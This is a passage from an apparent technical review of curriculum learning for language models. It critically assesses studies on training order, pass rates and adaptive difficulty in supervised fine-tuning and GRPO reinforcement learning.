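Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, came to a more favourable conclusion about order. They used supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 problems from MetaMath, and every version of a model trained on the same problems for three passes, so the mixture really was identical. They sorted the problems by ten measures, which they group into five families:

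- Problem difficulty covers the number of reasoning steps, the complexity of the notation, how hard the question is to understand, and the model's own pass rate. A larger model estimated the first three.
- Surprisal is how improbable the model finds the text of its own solutions, measured in two ways.
- Confidence margin is the gap between the model's first and second choice of next token.
- Predictive uncertainty is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, again measured in two ways.
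- Decision variability is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is highest when the model solves a problem half of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

Jia and colleagues trained copies of the base versions of Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). For each measure, they trained one copy of each model on the problems in ascending order and another on the problems in descending order. They also trained one copy of each model on shuffled data. All the copies then took five tests of 512 problems each. Jia and colleagues conclude that sorting alone can substantially change the results, and that the better direction depends on the model and the task.

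Some of the effects of training order are large. Llama solved 62.5% of the GSM8K problems after training on shuffled data. It solved 70.9% when training started with the problems that needed the most steps and 60.4% when training started with those that needed the fewest. Sorting by one of the uncertainty measures gave 70.1% in ascending order and 56.8% in descending order. On MATH, Llama scored between 17.8% and 24.0% after training on sorted data, depending on the sort, and 18.6% after training on shuffled data.

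With 512 test problems, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of up to 6 points. The study reports 300 scores for sorted copies, so a few of them would differ from the shuffled score by more than 6 points even if order had no effect.

The results for the shuffled copies also weaken the claim that sorting helps. On ASDiv, a set of school word problems, 52 of the 60 sorted copies did better than the shuffled copy of the same model. But half of the 60 trained in ascending order of difficulty and half in descending order. Since both orders usually beat random order, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason. A simpler explanation is that the shuffled copies happened to do badly on this test. The opposite happened with Mistral on MATH, where none of the 20 sorted copies beat the shuffled one. A single shuffled run per model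 is not a reliable baseline for so many sorted runs.

### Does the best direction depend on model and task?

Comparing ascending with descending order avoids this problem because it leaves out the shuffled copies. There are 150 comparisons (ten measures, three models and five tests). Ascending order scored higher in 69 and descending order in 80, with one tie.

No test clearly favours one direction, as some would if the best direction depended on the task. On each test, ascending order won between 12 and 16 of the 30 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The differences between the tests are too small to support Jia and colleagues' suggestion that descending order is better for simpler tests and ascending order for harder ones.

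The models differ more. Jia and colleagues also ran a second set of experiments in which they only sorted the problems into three tiers and shuffled them within each tier. These can serve as a rough replication:

| Model | Ascending order better, full sort | Ascending order better, three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Mistral | 12 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 25 of 50 | 20 of 49 |

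The last figure leaves out one comparison, where the published MATH scores appear to be a misprint. Gemma again scored higher with ascending order and Mistral with descending order in the second set of runs, so these differences may be real. However, there are fewer independent observations than there seem to be, because each pair of copies was scored on all five tests. In the first set, two Mistral copies trained on sorted data also have identical scores on all five tests, which suggests a copying error or a single run reported twice.

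Sorting by ascending pass rate or confidence margin puts hard problems first, because low values mark the problems that the model usually fails or is least sure about. The counts here reverse the order for those two measures and leave out decision variability, which isn't a scale from easy to hard. The contrast between the two models remains, with easy-first order winning 36 of 45 comparisons for Gemma and 16 of 45 for Mistral in the full sort.

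This modestly supports the claim about models but doesn't support the claim about tasks. Developers also can't use it to choose a direction for a new model. Jia and colleagues suggest that weaker models do better with hard problems first, but Gemma did better with easy ones first, even though it had the lowest score of the three models after shuffled training on three of the five tests. The three models come from three companies, so capability is only one of many possible explanations for the difference.

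Jia and colleagues' way of choosing which version of each copy to test may add to the noise. They checked each copy's error on a set of validation problems every 25 updates and tested the version with the lowest error, which wasn't always the final one. Some copies may therefore have stopped earlier than others, and a sorted copy that stopped early might not have finished its sequence.

### How much a repeated run can differ

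Without repeated runs, it is hard to know how large a difference between two orders must be to be meaningful. The size needed varies widely among studies that did repeat their runs. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) tested GRPO curricula on GSM8K with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a training run. Its main results ranged from 64.1% to 65.9%, and the spread across seeds was 0.2 to 0.8 points, so a difference of two points would be informative in that setting.

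In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026), by contrast, four runs of ordinary GRPO on Countdown differed only in their seed, yet two ended at 7.7% accuracy and the other two between 43% and 47%. With only one baseline run, a curriculum scoring 30% could have looked far better or far worse than random order, depending on the seed. Comparisons need more runs when training is less stable. Neither study shows how much the results of Jia and colleagues' fine-tuned models would vary between seeds, but a few points would be enough to explain many of the differences between them.

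### Starting with the hard problems

In reinforcement learning, there is a plausible reason to use descending order, which starts with the hard problems. A model's answers become less varied as training goes on, and it can't learn that an approach works if it never tries it. If the model trains on problems it can already solve while its answers are most varied, too little variety may be left for the hard ones.

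Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, compared training orders on generated programming problems, using the 8-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 and three seeds. Random order and easy-to-hard order both produced good results on easy test problems and weaker results on harder ones. A schedule that started with medium problems and moved towards easier ones did better on medium test problems but gained little on hard ones. Starting with the hardest problems was less successful. The model learned more slowly because it rarely earned a reward, and results varied much more between seeds because they depended heavily on a few lucky early successes.

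This is weak evidence for reversing the order. Sancaktar and colleagues caution that differences between curricula in their experiments were not always significant. The schedule that started with medium problems also left out the hard stage, so its content differed from that of the others. In a separate experiment, training only on medium problems gave better results on medium and hard tests than training only on easy ones. The researchers say it remains unclear whether the reverse schedule is any better than training only on medium problems.

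The easy problems in ordinary programming collections may be unrelated to the hard ones, so to make the easy stages more useful, they also had a language model write easier versions of 1,012 hard problems. One hard problem asks for the narrowest range of compass directions that covers every route out of each point on a map. The medium version does this for a single list of directions, and the easy version asks for the angle between two directions. Training on these related sets helped the model solve more of the medium and hard training problems than training on unrelated problems of similar difficulty. On the separate tests, though, the differences were marginal, both with a curriculum and with random order.

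"Reverse curriculum" is also the name of a different method, which Sancaktar and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. The model first completes a worked solution that is missing only its last part. As training continues, it gets less of the solution, until it has to start from the beginning. The problems stay the same but the task becomes harder, so this is an easy-to-hard curriculum despite its name.

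### Reports in favour of easy-to-hard order

Some recent work does report that easy-to-hard order was best. *mR3* (2025) compares six training orders for reward models that explain their scores in many languages. The orders included random, easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and several that started with English. The developers rated an example as harder the less often another model answered it correctly, and broke ties by length. They adopted easy-to-hard order because it scored best on validation examples. This is a sensible way to choose a recipe, but even if all six orders were equally good, the best of the six scores would usually be higher than the score for random order.

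In *LLM Complexity* (2026), the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 had higher average accuracy over three seeds with an easy-to-hard curriculum than with random order, and it also wrote shorter answers. But the curriculum changed the mixture of problems as well as their order. It drew each training example with a probability proportional to exp(−C/τ), where C is the example's difficulty score. The schedule raised τ during training, which made hard examples more common, but at any finite τ an easy example is still more likely to be drawn than a hard one. The model therefore saw more easy examples in total than it would have under random order, and Liu and colleagues found that the difficulty of the data can change the result of fine-tuning without any curriculum. Training another copy of the model on the same drawn examples in shuffled order would separate the effect of the order from the effect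 of the mixture.

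## Reinforcement learning on problems the model almost never solves

In supervised fine-tuning, a model can learn from a problem it can't solve, because the training data includes an answer to imitate. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it learns only from its own answers, and if they are all wrong, it gets no hint of what a right one looks like. Mordig and colleagues found no benefit from ordering problems from easy to hard, but even their smallest Llama model already solved 4% of the longest sums in its training set. Order might matter more for a model that almost never succeeds.

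### Eight wrong answers

If r is an answer's reward (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), GRPO gives it the score

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer scores +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. With four successes, the scores would be +1 and −1, so a correct answer scores higher when successes are rare. But if all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

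If the model's pass rate on the problem is p, all eight answers are right with probability p⁸ and all wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸. The chance of a useful group is therefore

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

The chance that a group of eight attempts is useful, meaning it contains both a success and a failure, is 99% at a pass rate of 0.5, 34% at 0.05 and 0.8% at 0.001. For a small pass rate p, it is close to 8p, so halving the pass rate roughly halves the number of useful groups. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result. In the direction where the training signal is weakest, its strength has an upper limit proportional to the pass rate. The paper calls the region of very low pass rates a "gradient dead zone".

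Sampling more answers per problem helps, but it takes a lot of compute. At a pass rate of 0.05, eight answers give a 34% chance of at least one correct answer. At a pass rate of 0.001, a developer would need about 415 answers for the same chance. If the model never solves the problem, sampling more answers doesn't help. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, describes a run on a task far beyond the base model's ability, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for all 156 steps.

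### Blocks, target numbers and competition problems

A curriculum could get around this by starting with problems the model can already solve and moving to the hard ones once its pass rate on them has risen. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, using GRPO with eight sampled answers per problem. They ran their main comparison on the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and repeated it on the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2.

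They divided each task into four levels, called trivial, easy, medium and hard. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange blocks, and the levels need one, two, four and six moves. In Countdown, it combines two, three, four or five given numbers to reach a target. For MATH, they used the benchmark's levels 1 to 4. Every schedule had a budget of 1,600 updates and 12,800 training samples:

- Random order draws a quarter of the problems from each level throughout.
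- Strict stages train on one level at a time and then drop it.
- The cosine schedule starts with 50% trivial, 33% easy, 17% medium and no hard problems, and gradually reverses these shares.
- The Gaussian schedule also shifts gradually, but the developer can set how fast it moves and how much it mixes the levels.

For the Gaussian schedule, picture the four levels at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, with a marker that moves from 0 to 3 during training. At step t of T, the marker is at x = 3(t/T)^β, and the level at position μ has the weight

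exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²).

The closer a level is to the marker, the more often its problems appear. A small β moves the marker away from the trivial end quickly, and a large σ mixes more levels at once. With β = 0.25 and σ = 0.75, the marker passes the easy level after about 1% of training and the medium level after 20%, but even the last updates draw 29% of their problems from the medium level. With β = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the marker passes those levels after 23% and 58% of training, and the levels overlap so little that the schedule is close to strict stages. Parashar and colleagues tried both settings and a third with β and σ at 0.5.

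These are the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores on the hard level, in percent:

| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| hard problems only | 0.0 | 18.1 | 38.2 |
| random order | 26.3 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| strict stages | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| cosine | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
| Gaussian, best of three settings | 32.9 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Gaussian, worst of three settings | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |

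For each of the three tasks, the best Gaussian setting beat random order, and on Countdown it more than doubled the score. But the best setting varied by task. The one that did best on Blocksworld scored 18.9% on Countdown, barely more than random order, and the one that did best on Countdown scored 10.5% on Blocksworld, less than half the random-order score. Parashar and colleagues write that the method doesn't need extensive tuning, but a developer who picked one setting without trying the others could easily have done worse than with no curriculum. The random-order score on Blocksworld is also uncertain, because they report it as 26.3% in one place and 21.1% in others.

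They also offer a proof that a curriculum needs fewer samples than training directly on the final task. The proof assumes that direct training takes m times as many samples as the curriculum's last stage, with m greater than 1. In their example, the two earlier stages together use 77% as many samples as the last one, so the curriculum needs fewer samples overall if m is above 1.77. The proof shows how large the saving in the last stage must be to offset the earlier stages, but the experiments have to show whether real tasks offer that saving.

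### Where the schedule hardly mattered

On MATH, all the schedules finished within 2.4 points of each other, probably because the model could already solve 17.6% of the hard problems before training. If each hard problem had that pass rate, 79% of groups would be useful from the first update, compared with fewer than 1% at Countdown's starting score of 0.1%. Training on MATH in random order therefore provided a signal from every difficulty level from the start, so a curriculum had little to add.

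These estimates are rough because pass rates vary from problem to problem and because Parashar and colleagues measured accuracy on the model's single most likely answer, whereas training samples more varied ones. A model that scores 0.0% may still succeed occasionally in training. They also gave partial reward for answers in the right format, so a group of eight wrong answers can still produce a signal if only some are in the right format, although that signal teaches only the format. This may be how the model got from 0.1% to 18.1% on hard Countdown by training on hard problems alone.

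### How strict stages can do harm

On Blocksworld, the model needed the trivial problems in training. When Parashar and colleagues left them out and mixed the other three levels, it solved none of the hard problems. But training on the trivial problems first also hurt performance, most clearly for Llama. After training in strict stages, Llama solved all the one-move problems and none of the longer ones. After training in random order, it solved all the one- and two-move problems, 94.1% of the four-move problems and 38.9% of the six-move problems.

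Parashar and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting on trivial tasks. In the first stage, a one-move plan always earns the reward. If the model keeps writing one-move plans when the problems need two, all its answers are wrong, and GRPO gives it no signal to stop. The curriculum would then have created the dead zone it was meant to avoid. Including some harder problems early on isn't always enough to prevent this. With the cosine schedule, a third of Llama's first problems needed two moves, but the result was the same.

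The other danger of training in strict stages is that the model gets through the later stages but forgets much of what it learned in the first, as the 1.5-billion-parameter model did. It solved 46.0% of one-move Blocksworld problems after training in strict stages, compared with 98.0% after training in random order. On two-number Countdown problems, it solved 57.7%, compared with 96.1%.

The declining learning rate may have made things worse for every schedule that leaves the hard problems until late. It followed a cosine curve in these runs, so the last updates changed the model least. This might be one reason the best setting on Blocksworld was the one that moved fastest to medium and hard problems.

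### Adding easy problems without ordering them

Training in random order did fairly well on Blocksworld from a starting score of zero, so a model can begin to improve without a curriculum as long as the data includes easier problems. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested what helps when a model gets no reward at all. They used a task that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 never solved. The model is given a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten points each leading out from the centre, and has to name the points on the way to a given tip.

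Prakash and Buvanesh first tried four training methods on the hard networks alone. One was a simple variant of GRPO, and two were meant to reward good intermediate steps by measuring how much each step changed the chance of a correct answer. The last encouraged varied answers, in the hope that at least one would succeed. All four ended with a success rate of zero. Scoring steps by their chance of success works only if some attempts succeed. When the researchers used stronger models to complete the attempts, the scores were no longer all zero, but the model being trained often ended up repeating the same characters.

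When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of small networks, with five branches of five points, the same simple variant of GRPO learned to solve the large ones, even with the problems in random order. They call this an implicit curriculum because the model gets its first rewards on the small networks, learns to explore a branch and back up, and then starts to succeed on the large ones. The problems that provide a signal change as the model improves, even though the data stays the same.

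Not every easy problem had this effect. Networks with only two branches taught the model to try two branches and then answer, which isn't enough when there are ten. When there were five branches with only two points each, the model could look up the answer in the list of connections, so it never learned to back up. In both cases it learned to solve the easy half of the data but none of the hard half. It is hard to tell in advance which easy problems will teach a useful skill, so Prakash and Buvanesh tried mixing all three easier kinds with the hard one in equal parts. This also worked, and they recommend it in practice.

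They also found that a model trained only on the five-by-five networks solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones, and a model trained on both kinds solved about 85%. Easy data alone was therefore enough for the model to solve most of the hard problems, even though it made no progress when trained on hard data alone. This easy-to-hard generalization supports Hase and colleagues' view of easy data more strongly than most of the fine-tuning results do, but it comes from one artificial task and one small model.

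### What pretraining has to supply

Easy problems help only if the model can solve some of them, and that depends on pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled this by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on generated arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations. They then trained copies of the model with GRPO, each on one range of difficulty, and measured the share of problems for which at least one of 128 answers was correct. This measure includes problems that the model can solve but rarely does.

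On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable but didn't enable it to solve any more of them. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, extended what it could do, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard for training on them to have this effect. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range of difficulty the model's "edge of competence".

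In a second experiment, they posed the same arithmetic in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school, and varied how much the model saw of one of them in pretraining. Pretraining included the first setting at every level of difficulty. The second appeared only in two-operation problems, whose share of the data ranged from zero to a small percentage. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with problems of two to 20 operations. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to handle it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems in that setting.

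The reinforcement learning data contained easy problems in the second setting as well, but they couldn't make up for the missing pretraining. This limits Prakash and Buvanesh's recipe, because their model could already read a list of connections and follow some of them, even though it had never solved the large networks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining has to supply the basic skills, which reinforcement learning can combine. They tested this only on very small models and artificial problems, so the 1% threshold probably doesn't carry over to larger models.

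A developer who has worked solutions can also raise the pass rate before reinforcement learning starts. Zhang and colleagues used part of a fixed amount of compute for mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, with problems of 11 to 14 operations. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, this did 10.8% better than using all the compute for reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning can make the curriculum unnecessary. Parashar and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen on worked solutions, and it scored 55.3% on hard Blocksworld, well above the best reinforcement learning schedule, but only 4.6% on hard Countdown.

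### The case for training on the hardest problems

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* gives what looks like the opposite advice. The study ran GRPO on the easiest, the hardest or a random tenth of the problems, as ranked by the model's own pass rate. The table gives the gain in accuracy on GSM8K in percentage points, with the share of updates that had a useful group in brackets:

| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
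|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 3.5 (3.7%) | 29.5 (19.0%) | 34.2 (34.1%) |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 8.3 (7.8%) | 34.9 (18.4%) | 39.4 (29.5%) |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 14.9 (6.6%) | 36.2 (21.5%) | 37.3 (40.2%) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36.5 (20.9%) | 39.4 (39.3%) | 40.3 (55.2%) |

The models sometimes solved even the hardest problems. Between 29.5% and 55.2% of updates on them included both right and wrong answers, far more than on the easiest problems, where the model was nearly always right. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* explains its results by this difference, and across models and tasks the share of groups with mixed answers was strongly related to the gain. The difficulty ranking was also coarse. The researchers tried each GSM8K problem only five times, and a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem fails all five attempts 59% of the time. GSM8K is school arithmetic,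 so its hardest tenth was within reach of these models, unlike five-number Countdown for the smaller Qwen2.5.

The advantage over a random tenth was also much smaller than the title suggests, at one to five points on GSM8K. It was larger for two of the three models on a second task, tracking objects as people swap them. The researchers also tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 15 AIME problems, with eight attempts at each. It solved five (33.3%) before training and six (40.0%) after training on the hardest tenth.

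The gains on GSM8K are also oddly large. A gain of 39 points means the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 started at 61% or lower, close to the 56% that Llama-2-70b had scored two years earlier. A newer model should have done much better, so some of the gain may have come from learning the expected answer format. If so, the model had answered some of the "hardest" problems correctly but in the wrong format.

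A result from Parashar and colleagues gives stronger support for training on hard problems. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 initially solved 1.0% of six-move Blocksworld problems. After training only on these problems, it solved 72.4% of them, compared with 53.3% after the best curriculum and about 38% after random order. But it solved only half of the one-move problems, which it mastered under every schedule that included them. Llama also started at 1.0% on the six-move problems, but it solved none of them after training on them alone. At a pass rate of 1%, about 8% of groups are useful, and whether the model starts to improve may depend on early luck.

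The advice to use hard problems and the advice to include easy ones therefore apply at different pass rates. On GSM8K, the models were close to mastering most of the data, and training on easy problems wasted updates because every answer was right. Training on hard problems also wasted updates on the star-shaped networks, where the models got every answer wrong.

### Splitting a hard problem into parts

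If no suitable easier problems exist, a developer can make some from the hard problem. Jiang and colleagues start with a worked solution and have another language model turn its intermediate results into a series of questions, each with an answer that a program can check. The questions get harder, and the last one is the original problem. The model being trained sees them all at once and answers them in order in a single response.

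Each part then gets its own GRPO score. Suppose a model answers a three-part problem eight times. Five answers get the first part right, two of these also get the second part right, and none gets the third. Ordinary GRPO would give every answer a score of zero, because none of them solved the original problem. When each part has its own group mean and standard deviation, a correct first part scores +0.77 and a wrong one −1.29, while a correct second part scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Each score affects only that part's text, so the model can learn from a correct first part even if the rest of the answer is wrong.

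Jiang and colleagues added two safeguards. A part counts as correct only if all the earlier parts are correct, so the model can't get credit by guessing a later answer. Half of the attempts at each problem use the multi-part version, and the other half use the original problem, because that is the form the model will be tested on.

Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the method scored on average 4.1 points higher than GRPO with the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3, and 1.9 points higher with the 14-billion-parameter version. On three especially hard benchmarks, the smaller model gained 3.7 points with one attempt per problem and 4.6 points with 64. The gain with 64 attempts suggests that the model could solve some problems it couldn't solve before, and hadn't only become more consistent.

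The method requires a worked solution for every problem, so it can't be used for problems nobody has solved. It also works only if the model can sometimes solve the earlier parts. Jiang and colleagues' proof that splitting a problem restores the training signal assumes that the pass rate on each of these parts is neither very low nor very high. The questions may also help because they reveal a route to the solution, though the model still has to find the answers. The researchers call this a curriculum, but it orders the parts within a single prompt, so the experiments don't show whether the easier parts should come earlier in training.

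### Why order mattered in one study and not in another

The gains from a good schedule on Countdown seem to contradict the null result of Mordig and colleagues, and there are few experiments that could resolve this. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found little evidence comparing ways of getting a model to discover better answers, such as choosing problems by difficulty.

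Part of the conflict disappears when we compare similar schedules. Mordig and colleagues tested strict stages and stages that kept the earlier levels, but not a gradual shift towards hard problems. For Parashar and colleagues' smallest model, strict stages beat random order by 13.4 points on Countdown, lost to it by 20.5 on Blocksworld and made almost no difference on MATH. These results are not evidence of a general benefit from easy-to-hard order either. Only the best of the three Gaussian settings helped consistently, and it also changed the mix of problems. On Blocksworld, the middle setting used 1,628 trivial and 4,595 medium samples, while random order used 3,200 of each.

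The cosine schedule allows a cleaner comparison because over the whole of training it draws equally from all four levels, as random order does. Only the order differs. These are the scores on the hard level, in percent, with random order first and cosine second:

| Model | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 26.3 → 0.0 | 18.1 → 15.8 | 46.3 → 47.6 |
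| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 38.3 → 52.0 | 41.7 or 23.6 → 35.7 | 57.4 → 58.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38.9 → 0.0 | 47.9 → 0.0 | 22.0 → 34.3 |

The study gives two different scores for the larger Qwen on Countdown after training in random order. Even excluding that result, the order of the problems apparently made a large difference in several cases, but easy-to-hard order was sometimes far better than random order and sometimes far worse. Llama's gain on MATH may partly reflect a bad baseline run, since training in random order left it below the 24.1% it scored before training.

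Chance probably explains some of these swings. Parashar and colleagues averaged over three seeds, but the study of closed-loop curricula found that Countdown scores can differ by tens of points between seeds. On hard Countdown, strict stages scored 31.5%, while the Gaussian setting closest to them scored 17.1%. If two such similar schedules can end 14 points apart, a 23-point lead for the best of three settings is weaker evidence of a real advantage than its size suggests.

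Starting pass rates are the most plausible reason for a real difference. Mordig and colleagues' smallest Llama scored 4% on the longest sums in its training set, and at that rate about 28% of groups are useful from the start. On hard Countdown, the figure was below 1%. The MATH results fit this explanation too, because the model started with a reasonable pass rate and the schedule hardly mattered. But low pass rates explain only why a model needs easier problems, which random order also supplies, and not why those problems should come first.

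The type of task could explain that. Mordig and colleagues' chain problems grow by one step at a time, so progress on one level leads directly to progress on the next, whatever the training order. In Countdown, each additional number multiplies the combinations to search, and a habit that works for two numbers may fail for five. A schedule that stays on each level long enough to build the skill, but not long enough to entrench the habit, could then beat random order. This would also explain why the best setting differed between tasks.

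A curriculum might also just speed up training. In random order, a quarter of the samples early in training are hard problems that teach the model almost nothing, and later a quarter are trivial problems it has already mastered. This waste matters more when the training budget is small. Mordig and colleagues trained on about 49,000 problems per run and updated all the model's weights, while Parashar and colleagues used 12,800 samples and updated only a small set of added weights. A longer run in random order on Countdown would test this explanation. If it reached 41% with four times as many samples, the curriculum would have saved computation without improving the final model.

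## Difficulty set automatically during training

The Gaussian setting that worked best on Blocksworld barely beat random order on Countdown, so a developer who sets a schedule by hand may have to tune it for every task. An adaptive curriculum avoids some of this work by adjusting the difficulty based on the model's current performance. Researchers used one to train the robot hand in 2019, and similar systems now exist for language models.

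### From three numbers to twenty

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) introduces 400 small programs called environments. Each one generates a single type of problem at any difficulty level from 0 up, with no upper limit, and checks the model's answers. The problems include sorting a list, completing a Sudoku and finding the integral of a function.

In each environment, the software draws problems uniformly from a range of levels, which it moves by a simple rule:

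- The range starts with level 0 only.
- The software counts the model's correct answers at the top level of the range. Once it has at least 128 answers there (eight problems with 16 answers each), it calculates the share that is correct.
- If the share is 90% or more, the top of the range rises by one level. The count then starts again, whether or not the range has moved.
- If the range now covers more than four levels, the lowest one drops out.

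In the sorting environment, a list at level d has about 3 × 1.1^d numbers, or three at level 0, eight at level 10 and 20 at level 20. Suppose the model gets 120 of 128 answers right (94%) at level 0. New problems then come from levels 0 and 1, and only the answers at level 1 count towards the next promotion. After four promotions, the range covers levels 1 to 4. If the model gets 110 of 128 answers right (86%) at level 4, the range stays where it is until a later set of answers passes. The range can't move back down, whereas the robot hand's ranges narrowed when performance fell.

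At a threshold of 90%, the model can still learn from most groups of answers. It learns nothing from a group in which every answer is correct, but at a pass rate of 90%, a group of 16 answers contains at least one wrong answer 81% of the time. The sorting environment also gives partial credit, so a group without a single perfect answer can still produce a training signal. If x of the N numbers are in the right place, the reward is (x/N)^10. Swapping two numbers in a list of 20 therefore earns 0.35, and getting only half of them in place earns about 0.001.

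### Moving ranges against fixed ones

To test the rule, Zeng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 separately on sorting and on multiplication. They compared the moving range with three fixed ones, covering levels 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100. With the narrowest range, the model mastered every problem, and the share of problems with differing rewards fell to zero. The two wider ranges kept producing a training signal, but from far fewer problems than the moving range did. On test problems from levels 0 to 19, the moving range did at least as well as the fixed range of 0 to 20, even though that fixed range matched the test.

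The widest range is a weak baseline because no amount of training could have made its level 100 problems solvable. By the formula for list length, level 100 means sorting about 41,000 numbers, but the model's answers were limited to 8,192 tokens.

A developer could perhaps find a good fixed difficulty range for one environment by trial and error, but not for hundreds. When the researchers trained four models on 256 environments together, the top difficulty level after 400 updates varied from 0 in some environments to 12 in others. When they instead trained the same models with a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment, the models consistently did worse on problems from 50 environments that neither version had trained on.

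This baseline had two disadvantages. No environment in the adaptive runs went past level 12, so at least eight of the baseline's 21 fixed levels, or 38% of its problems, were harder than anything the adaptive runs used. The test problems also came only from levels 0 to 4, which made up 24% of the baseline's problems. Every adaptive environment started at those levels, and some stayed at them throughout training.

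The adaptive and fixed runs therefore differed in which difficulties they contained as well as in order and pace. To separate these effects, a researcher could record the problems from an adaptive run and train a fresh copy of the model on them in random order. If the copy did just as well, the software would have helped by finding the right difficulty levels for each environment. To test whether difficulty has to follow the model's own progress, the researcher could train a different model on the problems in the recorded order, so that their difficulty followed the first model's progress instead.

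### A model that had stopped improving

*RLVE* reports results for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning for over 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems, until it hardly improved any more. Another 3,600 GPU hours on the same data raised its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic by 0.49 percentage points. Training on the 400 adaptive environments instead raised it by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours.

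The model could still learn, but adaptive difficulty may not have been the main reason it did. One run continued training on problems the model had already seen, while the other had an unlimited supply of new problems of 400 types. Variety matters a great deal on its own. In a separate experiment that used adaptive difficulty throughout, Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, and each increase improved performance on unseen environments. The comparison with fixed ranges on 256 environments did include ProRL-1.5B-v2, but it had the handicaps described above and did not include the six benchmarks.

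A second comparison, which started from a model with no previous reinforcement learning for reasoning, has a similar problem. With the same setup, training on the environments gave an average score about two points higher than training on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems. But the benchmarks covered programming and logic as well as mathematics, so a broader training set had an advantage regardless of the order of its problems.

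### Spelling words backwards

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, ran a smaller experiment, but it kept the task the same. Their library contains over 100 problem generators, and they used the one for spelling words backwards. They trained the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with GRPO, starting with three-letter words. Whenever performance passed 70% over 20 updates, the words became one letter longer. The baseline drew words of all lengths uniformly from the start.

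The model trained with the curriculum learned faster and ended with a higher reward. It also did better on 500 held-out examples, including the longest words. The held-out result is more informative than the training curves, because a model that starts with three-letter words will earn more reward early on than one that also trains on long words.

The "fixed difficulty" baseline in Stojanovski and colleagues is what other studies call random order, so their result contrasts with the null result of Mordig and colleagues. The adaptive rule could explain the difference, but so could the mix of word lengths, since the two runs didn't spend equal amounts of training on each length. A third run that lengthened the words on a fixed schedule would have shown whether the 70% rule contributed anything. Chance could also explain the difference, since the comparison used one task and one model, and GRPO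 runs on Countdown varied a lot between seeds.

### Choosing which problems the teacher solves

The clearest argument that training should follow the model's progress is mathematical. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) imagine a learner with many problems and an automatic check of final answers that is easy to run. A teacher can write out a correct solution to any problem, but this takes a lot of effort. The learner can choose problems for the teacher to solve based on which ones it currently gets wrong. It can't write new problems, and it has no information about how hard each one is.

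The main result concerns the number of solutions the teacher has to write before the learner's error rate falls to ε. Let d be the Natarajan dimension, a measure of how complex the class of possible models is. If we leave out constants and logarithmic factors, the number is

d/ε without the choice, and d with it.

With d = 100, reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the first number from 10,000 to 100,000 but hardly changes the second. The learner still needs about d/ε problems, but the teacher has to solve only a few of them.

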